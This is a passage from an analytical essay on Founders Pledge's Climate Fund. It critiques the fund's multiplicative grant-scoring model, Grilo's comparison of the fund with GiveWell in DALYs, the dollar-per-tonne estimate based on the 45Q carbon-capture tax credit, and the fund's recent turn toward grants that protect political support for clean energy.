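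Grilo argued for using the ratio of the two averages, and for testing the ranking by checking whether this ratio still favours B under other plausible assumptions. Ackva replied that the 91% was meant to show that grants can be compared confidently even when their absolute impacts are very uncertain, but described the general aim as finding the average of the ratios. That measure can mislead by making each grant appear better than the other. In the example above, the risky grant's impact divided by the safe grant's averages 5.45, while the safe grant's divided by the risky grant's averages 1.8. The choice between A and B is the same under either measure, since B has both the higher average impact and the better chance of having the greater impact.

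### How far to trust the ranking

The scores count some evidence twice. Direct air capture's high cost lowers A's technology score and is also the main reason for A's low hedginess. Ackva has said that the model allows for correlations between variables, but this doesn't remove the overlap, because positively correlated factors have a higher average product than independent ones. To remove it, the team would have to take cost out of one of the scores. The 2021 guide warned donors not to multiply overlapping multipliers.

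Many of the scores are also the team's own judgements, which can go out of date. In 2023 the team rated American and European capacity for innovation about equal, but gave the United States a wider range because of its partisan swings. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second Trump administration has since cut the Department of Energy's staff and cancelled innovation funding that Congress had already approved. Halving the American score would reduce B's lead from 33 to about 17. Removing hedginess as well would reduce it to about 7, so B would still lead after both changes if the technology estimate was roughly right. Founders Pledge used a newer impact model for its 2026 decisions about Europe, but its *Climate News & Research*, with entries up to November 2025, lists no explanation of the method more recent than the one from 2023.

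Leaving out a variable can distort a comparison as much as misestimating one. Ackva and colleagues acknowledge this and list what every real comparison should include. Their demonstration omits three items on that list: how much others have already tried, how many other groups do similar work, and whether existing policy would avoid the same emissions anyway. If 20 other groups were already promoting superhot rock in Washington, B could lose most of its advantage. The model also multiplies only positive numbers, so it cannot represent a campaign that provokes a backlash and raises emissions.

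Ackva and colleagues have a good reason to score every attribute before ruling anything out. A donor who first picks the best theory of change, then the best region and then the best organisation may miss a grant that is second-best on each but has the highest score when the attributes are multiplied together.

When a donor picks the grant with the highest score, that score will tend to be an overestimate, even if the scores are unbiased. This is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten grants are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with the 63-fold range above. The highest estimate will typically be about seven times too high. Comparing grants removes part of the problem, because errors common to all ten don't change their order, but the errors specific to each grant remain.

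The usual correction moves each estimate towards the average for similar grants, and moves noisier estimates further. If the errors were as large as the real differences between grants, a 33-fold lead would shrink to its square root, a little under six. The guide's pessimistic assumptions can't replace this correction, because equal pessimism about every grant cancels out when one estimate is divided by another, as shared uncertainty does.

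Using multipliers to decide where to search and what to expect there, as the guide does, is a better safeguard. Ackva and colleagues compare popular, well-funded climate strategies to a cat shelter in a wealthy neighbourhood. The shelter could conceivably be the best way to help animals with an extra dollar, but anyone who thinks so needs unusually strong evidence. This scepticism helps correct for estimates that are too high by chance, but the correction is weaker when the same team supplies both the initial expectations and the detailed scores.

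A high score also applies only to a particular grant at a particular time, which is one reason Founders Pledge gives for not publishing a list of the best climate charities. Many of its best opportunities can absorb only a few million dollars while a policy decision is open, and the next $100 million to the same group might achieve much less. Donors who give through the fund therefore rely on the team's judgement about each grant. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, used to recommend the fund because Founders Pledge managed it. According to its *Founders Pledge* page, Giving What We Can no longer lists the fund because it now follows only the recommendations of evaluators it has investigated and chosen to rely on.

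### Comparisons with other causes

B's score of 123 has no unit, so it can't show whether B does more good than a malaria charity. That comparison requires estimates of the tonnes averted per dollar and the harm each tonne does. The effect of climate advocacy also no longer cancels out, because a charity that hands out bed nets doesn't depend on it.

Grilo (2024), in *Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities*, attempted the comparison in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Grilo took 3.41 tonnes avoided per dollar, with a range of 0.182 to 31.4, from Founders Pledge's 2018 estimate for CATF, and multiplied it by 0.00957 DALYs per tonne. For GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, he assumed that about $5,100 saves a life worth 51 DALYs. He also included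 campaigns that press companies to treat chickens better:

| | DALYs averted per dollar | Compared with GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities | 0.00994 | 1 |
| Founders Pledge's Climate Fund | 0.0326 (0.00174–0.300) | 3.28 (0.175–30.2) |
| Chicken welfare campaigns | 15.0 | About 1,500 |

The estimate of harm per tonne depends on several other estimates. Grilo started with a study that valued the deaths caused by a tonne of CO2 at $17.10. He raised this to $167 by adjusting for inflation, the poverty of many victims, illness, and damage other than deaths. Converted into health, the $167 accounts for about two thirds of the 0.00957, and cleaner air accounts for the rest. The original study also gives a value of $36.60 for a much hotter future. Starting with that figure instead would raise the fund's lead over GiveWell from 3.3 times to about 5.9 times.

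On Grilo's figures, the fund matches GiveWell if it avoids a tonne for about 96 cents. His range for the fund includes costs well above and below that, and he left open whether the fund or GiveWell was better for people. The result for chickens depends on how much weight their welfare deserves. He assumed that the campaigns improve 8.2 chicken-years per dollar, and that the gain in each of those years is about twice as intense as an average year of human experience. Even if he had overestimated the campaigns' benefits a hundredfold, they would still be more than four times as cost-effective as the fund.

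A commenter called the 3.41 figure "not a credible number" because it assumed a realistic chance that CATF's advocacy would make nuclear reactors cheap enough to replace coal. The commenter thought this advocacy was as likely to raise emissions as to lower them, and objected to comparing speculation with results from randomised trials. Ackva had told Grilo that 3.41 was roughly right, and now defended a range of $0.10 to $10 a tonne without relying on the 2018 calculation. Ackva's argument started from direct action, which can avoid a tonne for $100. If advocacy is ten times as effective, the cost falls to $10, and a further tenfold gain from innovation, avoiding lock-in or attracting other donors lowers it to $1. Ackva then allowed for discounts, such as the chance that another donor would have paid, but did not say how large they were.

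The comparison with GiveWell depends on those discounts. Discounting by a combined factor of five would raise the cost to $5 a tonne and make the fund about a fifth as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. Across Ackva's whole range, the fund could be almost ten times better than GiveWell or ten times worse.

In an earlier post, Grilo had estimated a far higher figure for the same fund, 2,340 tonnes per dollar. Ackva had given him a 95% range of $0.0001 to $10 per tonne, and Grilo fitted a lognormal distribution to it. The median was 31.6 tonnes per dollar, but a small chance of enormous success made the average 74 times higher. That average would put the fund ahead of the chicken campaigns in the 2024 comparison, though Grilo thought it was probably an overestimate. A range this wide does little to settle a decision that depends on its average.

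Ackva suspected that the gaps between causes partly reflect how much risk each cause's funders accept, and asked how much better chicken campaigns were than helping chickens directly. Grilo roughly estimated that the campaigns were 250 times as cost-effective as rescuing birds from farms. By that estimate, direct rescue would be only about six times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, so most of the 1,500-fold gap would come from comparing advocacy with direct aid. A fairer test of the causes would compare climate advocacy with global health advocacy.

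Ackva nevertheless agreed that an extra dollar does more good when spent on farmed animals than on climate. Ackva had also told Grilo that climate is not the best use of an extra dollar for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The team therefore tries not to draw donations away from causes it considers more urgent.

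## Does advocacy for neglected technologies cut emissions?

The argument over whether innovation advocacy cuts emissions has centred on one example, CATF's work on the US federal tax credit for capturing and storing CO2 (45Q).

Congress created the Section 45Q tax credit in 2008 and capped it at 75 million tonnes of captured CO2 in total. In 2018 it removed the cap for new projects and increased the payment per tonne. *The Section 45Q Tax Credit for Carbon Sequestration*, a Congressional Research Service report, lists other changes, including a 12-year claim period and eligibility for smaller plants and direct air capture. The Clean Air Task Force (CATF) had campaigned for the expansion. One of the people Founders Pledge consulted thought the bill would very probably not have existed without CATF.

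### The estimate of a dollar a tonne

Ackva and colleagues worked through the example in an appendix to their 2021 guide. They put the cost of CATF's campaign at about $4 million and made three assumptions that they considered very pessimistic:

- There was a 5% chance that CATF was essential, because other groups would probably have pushed for the change anyway.
- If CATF was essential, it brought the larger credit forward by only two years.
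- There was a 50% chance that the credit had no effect on carbon capture.

They combined these with a forecast, published by CATF, of how much CO2 American power plants would capture. The result was $1.63 per tonne avoided in the United States. Working backwards from that price, two extra years of a successful credit would have to avoid about 98 million tonnes:

$4 million / (0.05 × 0.5 × 98 million tonnes) ≈ $1.63 per tonne

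Ackva and colleagues cared more about the effect abroad, where cheaper carbon capture might spread. They assumed a learning rate of 10% and a starting capacity of 240 megawatts (MW), the size of the Petra Nova project at a Texas coal plant. On those assumptions, the credit could halve the cost of carbon capture by 2030. They also assumed that the lower cost would lead the world to build 10% of the carbon capture found in typical scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C. This reduced their estimate to $0.11 per tonne avoided, which implies about 15 times as many tonnes as in the domestic estimate. They then assumed that CATF's average project was a tenth as cost-effective as its work on 45Q, which raised the estimate to about $1 per tonne.

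The learning step follows a simple formula:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

At a 10% learning rate, halving the cost takes about 6.6 doublings, which would bring capacity from 240 MW to about 23 gigawatts (GW), or 96 times the size of Petra Nova. The guide notes that the Global CCS Institute, which promotes carbon capture, uses 8% as its cautious rate. At 8%, growing to 23 GW would cut the cost by only 42%, and halving it would take about 76 GW. The reduction would also be smaller if the world already had 1 GW of relevant experience. In that case, growing to 23 GW at a 10% learning rate would cut the cost by 38%.

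None of these changes is large enough to invalidate the estimate. The weaker assumptions are that companies will build so much capacity and that other countries will respond to the lower cost. Without the benefits abroad, the estimate with the tenfold discount for CATF's average project rises from $1 to about $16 per tonne. But the 5% chance that CATF was essential may be far too low, and raising it to 50% would divide every cost per tonne by ten. Ackva and colleagues called the estimate "clearly wrong" but thought the true cost was more likely to be lower than higher.

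The estimate also counts only the money spent on advocacy. Taxpayers pay for the credit, which is now generally $85 for each tonne captured at a power plant or factory.

### Whether the credit could raise emissions

In January 2022, a commenter on Giving Green's comparison with Founders Pledge argued that these assumptions were not cautious, because they left out the possibility of harm. The estimate treats a coal plant with carbon capture as a replacement for a coal plant without it. The commenter thought that wind or solar power would usually replace the old plant if the government did not subsidise capture. The subsidy could then raise emissions, because a coal plant that captures 80% of its emissions still emits much more than a wind farm.

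The commenter's example was Coal Creek Station in North Dakota, which was due to close and be replaced by wind power. A new developer planned to keep it running and called the tax credits "essential" to adding carbon capture. A coal plant emits about a kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Capturing 80% of that would earn 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour at $85 per tonne, the rate CATF was then seeking. The commenter thought this was enough to keep some plants open.

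Giving Green's staff replied that coal was declining and that the credit was unlikely to save many plants. They valued carbon capture mainly for heavy industry, such as cement and chemicals, but accepted that the credit might raise emissions. The commenter asked why, in that case, Founders Pledge had used a study of coal and gas power plants, and why CATF had not campaigned for a smaller credit limited to industry. These are good objections to the estimate, although they don't rule out a benefit from capture in industry.

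If the 50% chance of no effect were instead a 50% chance of harm as large as the hoped-for benefit, the expected domestic benefit would be zero. But if the harm stayed within the United States, the global figure would rise only from 11 to about 12 cents per tonne, because the assumed benefits abroad are so much larger. The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether the technology gets cheaper, and whether other countries use it to clean up industry or to keep coal plants open.

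The commenter doubted that it would get much cheaper. Factories mass-produce solar panels, whereas a capture plant is a large engineering project that has to suit its site and the local geology. Some such technologies, including nuclear power, have become more expensive as companies built more of them. Ackva replied that the 10% rate already allowed for this, since the usual figure for solar was about 25%. The credit also supports some kinds of capture that are easier to standardise than coal capture, and Ackva was more optimistic about those.

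The commenter also asked why a charity needed to support a policy that coal companies and utilities were already lobbying for. Ackva answered that Democrats were more likely to take carbon capture seriously if a credible environmental group backed it, and that CATF would try to shape the law differently than a coal company would. The estimate already assumes a 95% chance that others would have pushed for the credit without CATF, so industry lobbying is a smaller problem for the estimate than the possibility of harm.

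### Wenar's criticism

The philosopher Leif Wenar brought the dispute to a wider audience in *Wired* in 2024. He criticized a claim by William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, that giving $3,000 to CATF could reduce emissions by 3,000 tonnes a year. Wenar traced the number to Founders Pledge's 2018 report. He objected that its author had asked CATF, some of its funders and some unnamed sources how successful CATF's campaigns had been, then combined their answers with a series of guesses.

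Ackva agreed that MacAskill should not have used the 2018 report as the main evidence, and recalled advising against it. Ackva had suggested arguing from the leverage of advocacy and the way policy makes technology cheaper. Ackva said Founders Pledge had not used the 2018 estimate since at least 2020. Ackva had also said in 2022 that the 45Q calculation had not driven any of the fund's grants and served mainly to explain why effects abroad could be much larger than effects at home.

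This answers the charge that Founders Pledge chose CATF because of one bad calculation. It doesn't independently support the dollar figure, which Founders Pledge continued to defend. The team estimated about $1 per tonne from the 45Q example in 2021, and Ackva later reached the same figure by applying multipliers to the cost of direct action. Both estimates depend on the same people's judgement of how much advocacy and innovation achieve.

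### Carbon capture since 2018

*Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, is the best evidence on what the credit has done. In March 2026, the United States had 33 carbon capture facilities, including four for direct air capture. The other 29 would amount to 23 GW only if they were all at power plants and averaged about 800 MW, more than three times the size of Petra Nova. Factories also use carbon capture, so the real total is probably far lower. Capacity would have to grow extremely fast to reach the forecast by 2030.

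A shortfall in capacity reduces the estimated cost savings less than proportionally, because the first few doublings need little construction. If companies built only a tenth of the 23 GW, a 10% learning rate would still cut the cost by 29%. But that figure is a prediction from the formula, and counting facilities can't show whether costs have actually fallen.

The number of corporate claims for the credit more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, although fewer than 20 corporations a year had claimed it before 2023. Plans for new facilities have increased markedly since 2020, and most of these facilities would store the CO2 permanently. GAO could not say how much of this growth the credit had caused. Some companies might have built their plants without it, and Congress made the credit more generous again in 2022, which makes the effect of the 2018 change harder to isolate.

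No federal agency has the job of finding out whether the credit works. Checks on individual claims have also been weak. In 2020, the Treasury's tax inspector general reported on ten taxpayers who had claimed the credit, and only three had an approved plan for monitoring the stored CO2. The tax authorities have since tightened the rules, but they verify how much CO2 companies store using a reporting programme that the Environmental Protection Agency has proposed ending.

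Much of the captured CO2 goes to oil companies, which inject it into old oil fields to push out more oil. Some of the CO2 stays underground. About half of the facilities that capture CO2 at its source supply this kind of oil recovery. Burning the extra oil offsets some of the benefit, unless that oil only replaces oil from elsewhere.

### The grants of 2020

After Joe Biden won the 2020 election, Founders Pledge gave $850,000 to CATF and $400,000 to Carbon180 so that both groups would be ready to work with the new administration on neglected technologies. Carbon180 asked for much more public money for carbon removal and for a federal programme to bring its cost down to $100 per tonne. The government started such a programme, and the 2021 infrastructure law provided $3.5 billion for direct air capture. Ackva and colleagues counted $30 billion in the same law for clean-energy measures that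 CATF had championed.

They judged the grants "quite successful" so far, since few others on the political left were pushing for these technologies, and promised a more rigorous review in 2022. But the effect would be hard to measure even in a careful review. If the two grants, worth $1.25 million, raised the chance of winning the $30 billion by a tenth of a percentage point, they moved $30 million in expectation, or 24 times their cost. Nobody can detect such a small change in the odds of a single law, so the public record can't show whether the grants were excellent or worthless.

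Public funding also takes time to produce working plants. Companies announced 31 direct air capture projects in the United States between 2021 and 2025, but in 2026 only three plants were under construction and four were operating.

### The budget law of 2025

In July 2025, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut back many of the clean-energy subsidies introduced under Biden. The technologies that Founders Pledge favours came through much better than wind and solar, as Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) shows:

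| Technology | Treatment under the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar | New projects must start construction before 5 July 2026 or produce electricity before 2028 |
| New nuclear and geothermal | Full credit for projects that start construction before 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Credit kept |
| Carbon capture | Credit kept, with about 40% more for CO2 that companies reuse |

The law also restricts credits for companies with certain foreign ties. Congress's tax analysts expected the changes to the two newest clean-electricity credits to save about $152 billion between 2026 and 2033. They expected the carbon capture credit to cost $10.9 billion more.

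This outcome fits the 2021 guide's advice to support technologies that don't need a government committed to climate action. But it is doubtful that the larger credit for carbon capture helps the climate. Companies used to earn a smaller credit for using CO2 in oil recovery than for storing it permanently, and now earn the same credit for both. Earth Track (2026) points out that oil producers can collect the credit and also sell the extra oil, while companies that only store CO2 earn only the credit. The Payne Institute's *Keeping Up with Carbon* also expects the change to increase oil recovery. The credit may have survived more because it benefits the oil industry than because of climate advocacy.

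Founders Pledge was fairly optimistic about the law as a whole. In *What Does the One Big Beautiful Bill Really Mean for the Climate?*, Ackva and Hannah Yang cited an estimate that the law would add 2 billion tonnes of emissions by 2035, about four months of current US emissions. They argued that the surviving credits were the most important globally. The United States would lose an estimated 140 GW of solar capacity by 2035, but that was less than 2% of forecast global capacity and would barely affect the price of panels. Keeping the geothermal credit would add about 10 GW of advanced geothermal power, twice the capacity that full repeal would have left.

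Ackva and Yang expect new technologies to save far more than 2 billion tonnes in the long run. The geothermal example supports a more modest claim, because at a learning rate of 20%, doubling capacity would make the technology 20% cheaper. That could make a large difference to emissions if geothermal power is close to competing with fossil fuels, but very little if it is still far too expensive. The extra emissions from the loss of wind and solar credits are more certain, though a later Congress could restore the credits.

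### How Founders Pledge changed its grants

Founders Pledge was more worried about attacks on the government's ability to support innovation at all. In *Robust to Risk*, published in November 2025, Ackva and colleagues estimated how much four political risks reduce the value of climate grants in the United States:

- smaller budgets for energy innovation (32%)
- a Congress that passes few new laws (43%)
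- staff cuts that leave agencies unable to do their work (30%)
- cancellation of funding by the administration (30%)

If the risks are independent, a grant to improve existing innovation programmes faces all four except the second and keeps about a third of its value. A grant to win new programmes faces all four and keeps about a fifth. If either grant would otherwise avoid a tonne for $1, the cost per tonne would rise to about $3 for improving existing programmes and $5 for winning new ones. The risks probably overlap, which would make the combined loss somewhat smaller, but each estimate is very uncertain.

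Ackva and colleagues believe the main obstacle to climate action is now the lack of a broad political coalition. They argue that donors spent at least ten times as much on left-leaning environmental groups as on right-of-centre ones, which left climate policy vulnerable when Republicans won. The 2021 guide had advised donors to prepare for worse politics, but Founders Pledge admits it focused on technological risks and did not invest heavily against political ones until 2023.

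Since then, Founders Pledge has moved from grants for particular technologies towards grants that protect the whole system of public support. According to its *Meeting the Moment* (2025), the Climate Fund granted $38.8 million in 2025, including $22.8 million through DEPLOY/US, which builds up and funds conservative groups that work on climate and clean energy. All such groups together had been receiving only about $30 million a year, so a grant this large also makes the field less neglected. Founders Pledge still looks for neglected areas, but it now considers political groups as well as technologies.

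The Climate Fund gave another $3.5 million to help former staff of Breakthrough Energy continue their work after Breakthrough Energy closed its policy programme in March 2025. Breakthrough Energy, founded by Bill Gates, had been the largest funder of advocacy for energy innovation. The fund also gave $2 million to the Energy Futures Initiative to document staff shortages at the Department of Energy, and paid for CATF to defend federal spending on clean energy. Outside the United States, it gave $5 million to Quantified Carbon for work on converting Asian coal plants to cleaner sources of heat, and $1.2 million to a group that coordinates innovation advocacy in Europe.

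Founders Pledge's clearest claim of success in 2025 concerns the Loan Programs Office, a federal lender that finances the first commercial projects of new energy technologies. Founders Pledge gave DEPLOY/US $1 million to coordinate eight conservative groups defending the office. Congress kept the office and provided $1 billion for a new lending programme. The energy secretary had also praised the office, so, as with 45Q, it is hard to know how much the campaign added. Lowering emissions also depends on more steps than with 45Q, since the office must still choose good projects and those projects must succeed.

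For 2026, Founders Pledge planned to grant at least another $40 million, with more attention to Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. The fund's published totals imply that it had granted about $18 million of this by September.

The new conditions also make neglectedness harder to use as a guide to giving. Many governments and companies now support nuclear power, partly because data centres need more electricity. This support makes progress easier but an extra donor less necessary. Ackva and colleagues say that simple rules, such as funding whatever is most neglected, fail in such cases, and that grantmakers need explicit estimates of how strong each effect is.
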